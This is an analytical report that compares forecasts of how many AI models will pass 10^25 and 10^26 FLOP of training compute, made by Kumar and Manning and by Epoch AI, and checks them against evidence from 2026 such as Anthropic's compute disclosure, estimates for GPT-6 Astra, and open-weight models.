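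Even with a steady median, the number of models above the relative threshold can vary widely from year to year, as the data for 2024 and early 2025 suggest. Throughout 2024, Gemini 1.0 Ultra had the highest compute estimate of any released model, so the threshold would have been about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At least nineteen models released or announced that year were above it: the seventeen above 10^25, plus Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. When xAI released Grok-3, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25. Among the models from the first half of 2025 with a numerical estimate, only five are above that: Grok-3 itself, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The estimates for the two Claude models are guesses, and some of Google's models might also be above the threshold, but about ten a year is plausible.

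A relative threshold also makes the count depend heavily on the estimate for one model. If Grok-3 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the lower estimate, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.4 × 10^25, would be above it too.

### The backtest

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023 by comparing its simulated counts with the number of models that had appeared. The actual count above 10^23 FLOP grew from 2 to 54 in those years, so the test covered a period of growth, but it is weak evidence about how well the method predicts future counts.

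The main problem is that Kumar and Manning fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which include every year of the test (2020 to 2023), so it should do well on those years. A stricter test would have set the inputs from data up to 2019 and then predicted the next four years. Their choice is understandable, because the stricter test would have left only three years of data to fit. But a good result in their test mainly shows that the four assumptions are consistent with each other.

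The backtest also used a slightly different method from the forecast. It drew the largest model share uniformly between 5% and 50%, which gives a median of 27.5%, compared with about 16% in the forecast. In the simplified formula, a share of 27.5% gives eight models within a factor of ten of the largest run, and a share of 16% gives fourteen. The count depends more on this input than on any other, so success in the backtest would not automatically carry over to the forecast.

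The backtest provides very little evidence about the thresholds that matter for regulation. The data include only four models above 10^25 FLOP, all from 2023, and none above 10^26. Relying on the backtest for these thresholds requires assuming that models near 10^23 in 2021 behaved like models near 10^25 a few years later.

The year 2024 is a fairer test because Kumar and Manning left it out of their data. Starting from 2023, the simplified formula predicts a largest run of 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and 13 new models above 10^25. The actual count was 17 by release date, or 20 by the published tallies. The prediction is decent, given that the count had been 4 the year before. But the reasoning behind it was partly wrong, since no estimate for a 2024 model exceeds 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers trained more models than the formula implies, and the models were smaller. With the 2023 share of nearly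 40%, the formula would have predicted only 8 models.

### Models missing from the data

Kumar and Manning discuss the bias from using only notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold falls further below them, so the data miss a larger share of the models above the threshold.

This effect can become large, as it did for the count above 10^23 FLOP. In spring 2025, Epoch AI put at least 324 models above that threshold, but only 84 of them were both notable and had a compute estimate. A forecast based on only those 84 models would have been almost four times too low. At that time, Grok-3's estimated training compute was about 4,600 times the 10^23 threshold. In the simplified calculation, the largest run of 2028 uses about 1,800 times as much compute as the 10^25 threshold, so the count above 10^25 could have a similar problem by then.

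The missing models affect this method mainly through k, the exponent that determines how compute is divided among models by size. Leaving out small models hardly changes the other inputs, because they add little to total compute, but it makes the distribution look more top-heavy than it is. The next table compares the new notable models in Kumar and Manning's data for 2023 with the predictions of different values of k for that year, given a largest run of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and total training compute of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

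| Training compute (FLOP) | Notable models, 2023 | k = 1 | k = 0.9 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 14 | 6 | 9 | 13 |

All three values of k match the top row, and k = 0.9 also matches the middle row. In the bottom row, even the lowest k in Kumar and Manning's range gives too few models, and k = 0.8 is the closest. The data cover only one year and only notable models. Including other models would make the best value of k even lower.

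That makes little difference to the forecast for 2025, when both thresholds were close to the frontier, but it could make a large difference for 2028. The formula gives 47 new models above 10^25 FLOP in that year, and the number rises to 63 with k = 0.9 and 87 with k = 0.8.

The bias is probably smaller than the fourfold gap at 10^23 FLOP, because models trained with 10^25 FLOP are more expensive and so harder to overlook. At mid-2025 rental prices, a run of 10^23 FLOP cost about $140,000, which many university groups can afford. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $14 million. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold each year, as Dean assumed, it will still cost around $4 million at the end of 2028. Such a model would pass Epoch AI's older cost test for notable models but not the newer 1% rule.

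Undisclosed compute is likely to be the more lasting problem because it also affects the largest models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 27 closed systems and found no training compute figure for 19 of them, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Missing figures also distort the later count used to check the forecast. Together, the gaps make 165 more likely to be too low than too high as a forecast of all models above 10^25 FLOP. The forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP should be less affected because that threshold will be ten times closer to the frontier.

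## May 2025: a forecast that starts from the largest training run

On 30 May 2025, about a month after Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI published a forecast with input from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Epoch AI projected the largest training run of each year and estimated the compute of every other model relative to it, whereas Kumar and Manning had projected total AI compute and divided it among models. Epoch AI's median scenario has about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

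### From a budget to a training run

For each year, Epoch AI projected the purchase cost of the cluster that trains the largest model, including servers and networking as well as chips. It multiplied that cost by the computing speed a dollar of hardware provides and by the length of the training run.

It put the cost at about $3 billion at the start of 2025. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and network, cost $24,000 to $48,000. A large run achieved 20% to 60% utilisation and lasted about 100 days. The middle of each range gives about 83,000 chips and this total:

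($3 billion ÷ $36,000) × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The same budget buys 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP with the most expensive chips and the lowest utilisation, and 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP with the cheapest chips and the highest utilisation.

Epoch AI dated these H100 figures to July 2023, ten months after the chip became available, because developers have taken about that long on average to train and publish models on new hardware. It assumed that the best chips become about 1.4 times faster each year and slightly more expensive, so each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much speed. By the start of 2025, a year and a half of this improvement raises the total to about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is close to the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok-3, but the comparison is a weak test of the forecast because Grok-3's cluster and training run were among the examples used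 to set the starting cost and duration.

From then on, the largest run grows because all three factors grow. In the median scenario, the annual rates are:

3 (investment) × 1.3 (speed per dollar) × 1.13 (duration) ≈ 4.4

Apart from rounding, this matches the historical growth in training compute, which Epoch AI put at 4.6 times a year. They match because Epoch AI calculated the tripling of investment by dividing the growth in training compute by the other two factors, rather than measuring it from company budgets. Splitting the trend into money, chips and time therefore adds nothing to the median scenario while all three keep growing at their usual rates, but it is useful when one of them is likely to slow down.

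Companies can't keep making their training runs longer forever. A separate Epoch AI analysis of 38 leading language models found that longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in scale since 2018, and that this source of growth could end after 2027. The forecast relies much less on longer runs. In its median scenario, runs lengthen from 100 days to about six months by 2030, which accounts for about a twelfth of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

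The investment figures are slightly inconsistent. If the cost of the largest cluster tripled every year from $3 billion at the start of 2025, it would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028. In the median scenario, it reaches $200 billion in 2030, and investment slows only then. Reaching $200 billion in five years requires 2.3-fold growth a year. Combined with the other two factors, that would make the largest run grow 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. The difference matters for forecasts of the largest model, but much less for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, because the largest run would be far above that threshold by then.

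*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) also supports the $200 billion figure. It found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer had grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. Starting from $7 billion in March 2025, when xAI had doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips, that trend reaches $200 billion in mid-2030. Some of the team worked at Epoch AI, but they measured the cost of computing clusters directly, so this is a reasonably separate check. They expected such a cluster to need about 9 gigawatts (GW) of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses.

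### Placing the other models

To estimate the size of every other model, Epoch AI compared notable models from 2010 to 2024 with the largest training runs of their time. A few were close to the largest and many were far smaller. This pattern showed no clear trend over time, so Epoch AI combined data from all fifteen years. Individual years still differ enough that using the pattern from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two.

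Epoch AI then adjusted the pattern to fit a separate projection of how many models each year would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The adjustment moves models towards or away from the frontier without changing their total number.

Under these assumptions, a $200 billion cluster in the median scenario for 2030 would train a model with roughly 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI expected 162 notable models that year, 11 of them above about 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the largest run. It would adjust the historical distribution so that about 11 in every 162 models fell in that range, draw 162 models from it at random, and count how many were above 10^26 FLOP.

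The number of models is an input to this forecast, so it limits the count. Epoch AI projected 61 notable models with known compute for 2025, growing by 18% a year, or about 440 in total from 2025 to 2029. Unless that input changes, the forecast can't exceed about 440 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, however much investment grows. Kumar and Manning's method has no such limit because it derives the number of models from the amount of compute.

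### The three scenarios

Epoch AI varied three inputs between scenarios: investment in the largest run, the total number of notable models, and the number of models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
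| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building in 2025, one of which would have 400,000 chips and cost around $17 billion, but then stop increasing their investment. Only one or two developers keep training at the largest scale. Epoch AI combined low investment with high concentration mainly to get the lowest plausible count, and concedes that the two needn't occur together.

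In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy. They pay for a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030, and many developers train models close to the largest. The figure of 56 such models assumes that they make up 18% of all notable models. The top of the range partly reflects earlier staff opinion, because Epoch AI chose that percentage mainly to match a July 2024 staff forecast, whose average 90th percentile was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

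The total number of models is also uncertain. Linear growth of three or four models a year fits the data for 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth does, but exponential growth fits better if the data start in 2000. Epoch AI used exponential growth for the median and linear growth for the conservative scenario. For the aggressive scenario, it used 25% growth a year, the rate up to 2021, on the assumption that the slight fall since then was due only to late reporting.

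In the median scenario, the cumulative count of models above 10^26 FLOP is about 10 at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027, 80 at the start of 2028 and 235 at the start of 2030. The count therefore grows more slowly than an exponential, as it does in Kumar and Manning's forecast. The first models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after the first above 10^26, and there are more than 100 by 2030.

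Each scenario's 80% interval accounts for uncertainty in chip prices and speeds, the length of training runs and the spread of models by size, but not in the three inputs that define the scenarios. Epoch AI also didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the range from 61 to 528 isn't an 80% interval and has no stated probability.

### Models without a compute estimate

All three scenarios count only notable models with a compute estimate. Epoch AI argued that this makes little difference because the two groups are converging. It projected 88 notable models for 2025 in total, against 61 with an estimate, but 155 against 140 for 2030. (The table's figure of 162 models is a little higher than this 140, though both are supposed to follow from 18% annual growth.)

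This argument is weak. The gap closes only because the number of models with an estimate had grown by 18% a year since 2010, and that of all notable models by 12%. If both rates continued, models with an estimate would outnumber all notable models from about 2032, which is impossible. Developers were also publishing fewer details of their training by 2025, as Epoch AI noted, so the gap seemed more likely to widen.

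The forecast also leaves out models that aren't notable. By 2030, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would use only about a thousandth of the largest run's compute, but it would still cost nearly $40 million to train if it cost $140 million in 2025 and price-performance improved by 1.3 times a year. The gap between the number of notable models and the number of all models should therefore be smaller than the fourfold gap at 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but 235 is still better read as a low estimate of all models above 10^26 FLOP in the median scenario.

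### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI tested the forecast by moving one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value and recalculating the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

In the first few years, the number of models near the largest run strongly affects the count of models above 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP, every model above 10^26 is within a factor of four of it, so the count depends on how many other developers train at nearly that scale. By 2030 this input hardly matters, because the largest run is far above 10^26 in every scenario and most models that pass the threshold aren't near the frontier.

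The total number of models matters more to the forecast each year for the same reason. If most notable models are above 10^26 FLOP, the best predictor of how many exceed that threshold is the total number of notable models. The historical spread of model sizes matters throughout the forecast.

Investment has a smaller effect, even though the aggressive scenario has 33 times as much investment in 2030 as the conservative one. Compute growth likewise has a smaller effect in Kumar and Manning's forecast. Chip efficiency and the length of training runs matter least, because each is uncertain by only a factor of 3 to 10.

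Estimating the largest training run takes three of the forecast's six inputs and is the least troublesome part. The predicted number of models by 2030 depends more on how many organisations train notable models and how far behind the frontier they are, and both of those inputs come from simple extrapolations.

### The power check

The scenarios specify only the largest run, so Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough hardware and electricity for all the others. It added up the training compute of every projected model, calculated how many of the best chips it would take to do that much computation in a year, and multiplied that number by the power each chip uses.

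The first version failed the check because its median and aggressive scenarios needed more power in 2030 than seemed reasonable. Epoch AI therefore cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario, and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

After the cuts, training in the median scenario needs about 1 GW in 2026 and 50 GW in 2030. AI data centres had about 11 GW of capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI expected roughly 100 GW by 2030, so training notable models would use about half of all AI power that year. The aggressive scenario needs 700 GW, seven times the expected capacity, and $13 trillion of hardware. Epoch AI called this scenario plausible but unlikely, which seems to overstate its likelihood.

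The 50 GW figure may be somewhat high for the median scenario. Another Epoch AI analysis put the largest individual runs at 4 to 16 GW by 2030, a range that includes the 9 GW from Pilz and colleagues. If a 9 GW cluster spends half the year training the largest model, and all notable models together take five times as much compute as that model (the ratio in the median scenario), training would use about 23 GW averaged over the year.

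It is more doubtful that developers would devote that much of their capacity to final training runs, since Denain and Wu found that these runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If final runs took 10% of the 100 GW expected in 2030, they would have a fifth of the power in the median scenario. A fivefold cut in compute across all models would offset about one year of growth at the historical rate, so the projected count would be reached roughly a year late.

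### Staff forecasts and the backtest

On 24 March 2025, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast two of the inputs: investment in the largest run in 2028, and the number of models near the largest run in 2027. It then chose scenarios that roughly match the average answers. According to the report's acknowledgements, the forecasts helped calibrate the scenarios and validate the assumptions. The forecasts can't validate scenarios chosen partly to match them, but they do show that people who worked with the data every day found the extrapolations believable.

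The backtest is better evidence. Epoch AI fitted its method to data up to the end of 2022, predicted how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024, and compared the predictions with the actual counts. The average error was 5 models. When the method used data only up to the end of 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5.

This is a stricter test than Kumar and Manning's, because the method had to predict a year it had not been fitted to. An average error of 5 models is still large for high thresholds. Counted by release date, 17 models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so an error of 5 would be about 30%.

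The test also covers only one year, which was recent enough for some models to be missing from the data. To estimate the largest run, Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute and skipped the method's first stage, which calculates that run from investment, chips and duration. The backtest therefore supports how the forecast spreads models below the frontier, but not its predictions of spending.

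### How the two forecasts compare

The table shows the two central forecasts for the cumulative number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP. The April figure for 2027 comes from the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's method, and the May figure for 2028 is interpolated from Epoch AI's figures for the years on either side.

| End of year | April: Kumar and Manning | May: Epoch AI, median scenario |
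|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | about 10 |
| 2026 | 24 | about 30 |
| 2027 | about 48 | about 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | about 140–160 |

The forecasts are close for 2025 and 2026 but diverge quickly afterward. By the end of 2028, Epoch AI's median is nearly twice Kumar and Manning's, and at or above the top of their 90% interval.

Slightly faster growth in the largest run, 4.6 times a year against 4.1, explains only a little of this difference, and most of it comes from the smaller models. Kumar and Manning's method puts about 14 models in each factor of ten below the largest run. Epoch AI had fewer models near the largest run, six or seven in 2025 if we work back from 11 in 2030 at its growth rate of 11% a year. But the historical data have many more models further down, and these start to pass 10^26 FLOP as the whole distribution moves up.

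The May forecast looks more realistic on this point. Kumar and Manning's own data for 2023 have more models in each lower factor of ten of training compute, so a method that puts equal numbers in each will undercount models once the threshold is far below the frontier. The April forecast has the advantage of limiting total compute from the start, whereas Epoch AI had to check total resources afterwards and adjust the scenarios by hand.

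The two methods give similar forecasts for 2026, although one starts from the total and the other from the largest run. Their agreement is little evidence that either method works, because a much cruder method, extending the recent past, gives nearly the same answer. Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP about two years after GPT-4 passed 10^25. If the count above 10^26 followed the count above 10^25 with a two-year delay, there would be 4 models by the end of 2025 and 21 to 24 by the end of 2026.

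Both forecasts also rely on Epoch AI's data on notable models, so any error in those data affects both. Dean, whose compute projection Kumar and Manning used, commented on a draft of the May forecast.

More importantly, both forecasts assume that released models grow in size as computing power grows. In September 2025, Epoch AI observed that the training compute of the best models was already growing more slowly than expected, even though companies were still expanding their infrastructure quickly. A company can use new chips for experiments, post-training or serving customers, none of which necessarily adds a model above the threshold.

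Better algorithms make the problem harder, and neither forecast models how they affect the size of the models developers choose to train. Epoch AI cited estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. It reasoned that this could raise investment by making the next model more valuable, or lower it if capabilities plateau sooner. Developers could also use the gains to train good models with less compute. Anthropic seems to have done so in 2026, when most of its new Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

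## 2026: what is known of the newest models, and how the forecasts fared

By the end of 2026, at least five released models had a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP, compared with forecasts of 24 and about 30. Developers published so little about their newest models that missing data could explain much of the gap. But a disclosure by Anthropic, along with figures on chips and spending, suggests that the true number, probably between 7 and 20, also fell short of the forecasts.

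### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP. IT之家 reported him as saying that some used considerably less, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute Anthropic needs. He credited much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up that the limit includes post-training as well as pre-training.

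McCandlish gave an upper limit for most of the models, but he did not name them or give a total for any. He said that the models below the limit of 10^26 FLOP included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", so at least two leading models must have stayed under it. Without that remark, "most" could have been true even if every flagship was above the limit, because Anthropic also sells small, cheap models that nobody expected to pass it.

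He also didn't explain how Anthropic counts compute, beyond saying that the figure includes post-training. It isn't clear whether it also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, or the compute used for a larger model that a Claude model learned to imitate.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from prices and hardware, replied in backslashN's thread with guesses about which models used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, did, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less, and that Opus 5.0 may have as well.

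Nesov had to lower his own earlier estimate to fit the disclosure. He had guessed that the Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. He now thinks 450 billion and 60 are more likely. The parameter-and-token rule gives:

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP (earlier guess)

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP (revised guess)

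If the revised guess is right, a careful outsider's estimate was about four times too high. McCandlish's statement covers only models released in 2026, but it makes Epoch AI's guess of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, look less likely.

Nesov also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI continue pre-training models they have already released, instead of starting each new version from scratch. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, and that Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from the base model behind Mythos 5. If so, a count of base models is harder to define. A model released at 8 × 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 after another 2 × 10^25 of pre-training, without anyone starting a new model.

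### GPT-6 Astra

The highest public estimate of training compute for a 2026 model is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It comes from a New York Times article of 15 October 2026, which other newspapers reprinted, including the Oman Observer as *What are data centers doing?* (2026). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI industry, the Times put training at 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10^27) for GPT-6 Astra.

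Parekh also describes the increase as fifty million times, which gives a more precise figure:

1.8 × 10^19 × 50 million = 9 × 10^26 FLOP

The Times based its numbers on estimates by Epoch AI, so this is an outside estimate and not a disclosure by OpenAI.

A figure of 9 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is at least plausible given how much hardware OpenAI had. At 40% utilisation, that much training would take about 265,000 H100 chips for 100 days. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025 to OpenAI, or roughly 1.5 to 2.3 million H100 equivalents. Training GPT-6 Astra would have used 12% to 18% of that capacity.

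GPT-6 Astra was very probably trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The estimate of its compute is just under 10^27 FLOP, but is too uncertain to show whether the model passed that threshold too. If the estimate is as uncertain as those in Epoch AI's least precise grade and the errors are log-normal, there is an 86% chance that the true figure is above 10^26 and a 48% chance that it is above 10^27. OpenAI may well have trained the first model above 10^27 FLOP, but nobody outside the company can tell.

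The estimate also suggests that growth has slowed. GPT-6 Astra used about 43 times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier. Compute therefore grew roughly 3 times a year, compared with the 4 to 5 times a year typical of the largest runs since 2020. The increase over Grok-3 was only about twofold in at most 20 months.

### Google, xAI and Meta

The available evidence on Google, xAI and Meta is mostly about how many chips they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates of the compute available to five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The estimates combine compute used for research, training and running models for users, so they show only what a company could have trained.

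All three companies could easily have passed 10^26 FLOP. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, equal to 2 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. A seventieth of those chips could do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

But judging by Anthropic's disclosure, a developer's computing capacity is a poor guide to the size of its models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list used Google's and OpenAI's ample hardware as evidence that some of their models had passed 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also had ample hardware in 2026, yet most of its models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, so the same argument would have wrongly placed most Claude models above that threshold.

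### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish enough information to calculate training compute. A model passes 10^25 FLOP when the product of its active parameters and training tokens exceeds about 1.7 × 10^24. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

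The start-up Magic compared four recent open models with its own, in a way that also reveals how much compute they took. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, or roughly half of what GPT-3 took. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so DeepSeek V4 Pro comes to:

0.5 × 3.1 × 10^23 × 50 ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

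Magic's charts allow a similar calculation for the other models. They show how well each model predicts unseen text, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. They also give the ratio of the compute each open model used to the compute Magic's method would need for the same score. On private computer code, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202, the same as a Magic model labelled 10^23 FLOP, and its ratio was 48. Multiplying 10^23 by 48 gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

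The table averages this calculation over code, research papers and mathematical reasoning. The low figures are based on a literal reading of the labels on Magic's own models. The high figures come from scaling all four results so that the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro matches the figure of 8 × 10^24.

| Model | Developer | Pre-training compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 6–8 |
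| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 4–6 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2–3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 2–3 |

All four are below 10^25 FLOP, so they don't take DeepSeek or Moonshot past that threshold for the first time. DeepSeek V4 Pro is close. If its pre-training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, post-training would need only a quarter as much to bring the total to 10^25. Nvidia had already passed the threshold in 2024 with Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its newer model seems to have used at most a third as much.

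The training compute of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, is less certain. Magic cites a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2, and a 3.3-fold gain for Meta's Muse Spark, but these gains don't show how much compute Moonshot or Meta used. Kimi K3 would have passed 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained it with a little over three times the compute of Kimi K2, or about five times if the lower figure for K2 is right.

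### Why outsiders lost sight of the largest models

Benchmark imputation, which gave Epoch AI figures for many closed models in mid-2025, works only if developers get roughly similar results from the same compute. Magic's results show that the method could now fail badly. If Magic had kept its training details secret, a curve fitted to the leading open models would have overestimated its model's compute about fiftyfold. The overestimate would have ranged from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematical reasoning, so the choice of test would have changed the estimate by almost a factor of three.

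In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published how the loss of their models had fallen over time. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But it has the same weakness as test scores for counting models, because a lower loss can come from more compute or from a better method. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, however much compute that took.

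The least is known about the models that matter most for the count. Our World in Data, a research publication that charts Epoch AI's figures, reviewed the evidence in early December. Most of the figures are indirect estimates, and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, warns that they can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that half of the notable models are missing from the chart because nobody could estimate their compute.

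The missing half consists mainly of frontier models. Ritchie also describes a timeline of the leading models. Developers have not reported the total training compute for any of them, and almost all of those from the past year lack even a crude estimate. The companies could fill these gaps quickly, because they already track the figures for reports to regulators.

On 24 November 2026, Epoch AI's page on models above 10^25 FLOP, the best-known count, was also about a year and a half out of date. It still listed thirty-three models, none released after mid-2025, described Llama 4 Behemoth as in training, and gave the old, much lower figure for GPT-4.5.

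### The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP

The table compares the two forecasts with the evidence. Kumar and Manning's forecast of the largest run comes from the simplified version of their method. Epoch AI's is the 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP that its inputs imply for the start of 2025, multiplied by 4.4 for one year of growth.

| | Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2025 (median scenario) | Evidence in December 2026 |
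|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 FLOP, end of 2026 | 24 | about 30 | At least 5 with an estimate; probably 7–20 in total |
| Largest training run | 1.4 × 10^27 during 2026 | 1.8 × 10^27 at the start of 2026 | About 9 × 10^26 |

The five models with an estimate are Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Two are doubtful, because Opus 4 may be below the threshold and Grok 4 may share a base model with Grok-3.

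Epoch AI's forecast, read literally, has clearly failed. It covered only notable models with a compute estimate, and Epoch AI expected the share of models with an estimate to rise, but among leading models that share fell almost to zero. However, a government that wants to know how many developers it will have to regulate needs the number of models that exist, including those whose compute nobody can estimate.

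That number has to be estimated developer by developer. The ranges below are rough judgements, and the one for Google, xAI and Meta is little more than a guess based on their resources.

| Developer | New models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1–3 | The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and capacity for more |
| Anthropic | 1–3 | McCandlish's statement and Nesov's guesses |
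| Google, xAI and Meta together | 2–8 | Hardware only |
| All others | 0–1 | Strong open models still near or below 10^25 |
| Total | 4–15 | |

Adding the three to five models that most plausibly passed 10^26 by the end of 2025 gives a total of 7 to 20.

Developers would have had to release about twenty models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to reach 24. Seventeen models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024, but they came from eleven developers. Only about five companies were clearly able to train repeatedly at 10^26 in 2026, so each would have needed about four new models, counting all versions of the same base model as one. Anthropic almost certainly fell short of that, unless it released far more models than is publicly known. A total of 24 is still possible if Google, xAI and Meta were unusually productive, but it seems unlikely.

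Epoch AI's conservative scenario, which projected about 10 models by the start of 2027, is closer to the evidence than its median projection. But the scenario assumed that investment would level off, and companies kept investing heavily. They seem to have put most of the new compute into uses other than training more huge models.

### The forecast for 10^25 FLOP

Kumar and Manning's forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 may have been roughly right. There were 33 in mid-2025, so reaching 77 required 44 more in eighteen months, or about 2.4 a month. At the 2024 pace of 1.4 a month, the total would be 58, and at the early 2025 pace of two a month, it would be 69.

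McCandlish's statement is consistent with healthy growth in the number of models above 10^25 FLOP. He expects a legal threshold at 10^25 to cover more Claude models than one at 10^26, so some Claude models must fall between the two. The same is probably true of many other closed models, since a flagship trained with a tenth of 10^26 FLOP still reaches 10^25.

Open models, by contrast, may be holding the count down. In 2024, Nvidia and Meta had to use more than 10^25 FLOP to make the strongest open models of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra are much newer but apparently used less. If these two are typical, better methods have kept many open models below the threshold.

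Missing data is the main problem with the count above 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has published a systematic search to replace the mid-2025 list, and the evidence is consistent with a total anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. The low count above 10^26 FLOP seems to reflect both missing data and a real shortfall against the forecasts.

### Chip growth

The growth of computing power is the easiest of the forecasts' inputs to check. Kumar and Manning assumed 4.1 times a year. Epoch AI's chip data show total capacity growing about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In the simplified version of their method, replacing 4.1 with 3.3 from 2023 on has these effects:

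| | Growth of 4.1 times a year | Growth of 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2026 (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^26 |
| Models above 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 | 18 |
| Models above 10^25, end of 2026 | 77 | about 70 |

With the lower rate, the predicted largest run is close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and 18 models above 10^26 FLOP is just inside the plausible range. So a modest error in one input could explain much of the miss. The agreement on the largest run may be luck, though, because the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is so uncertain.

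Growth in the capacity added each quarter, already far below its 2023 rate, may be slowing further. Epoch AI found some sign of this, though it wasn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had only recently begun shipping its Rubin chips.

A worldwide shortage of chips can't explain the missing models. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, training all the models released in 2026 takes about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in total. At 40% utilisation, the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January could do that in a year using about 5% of their time.

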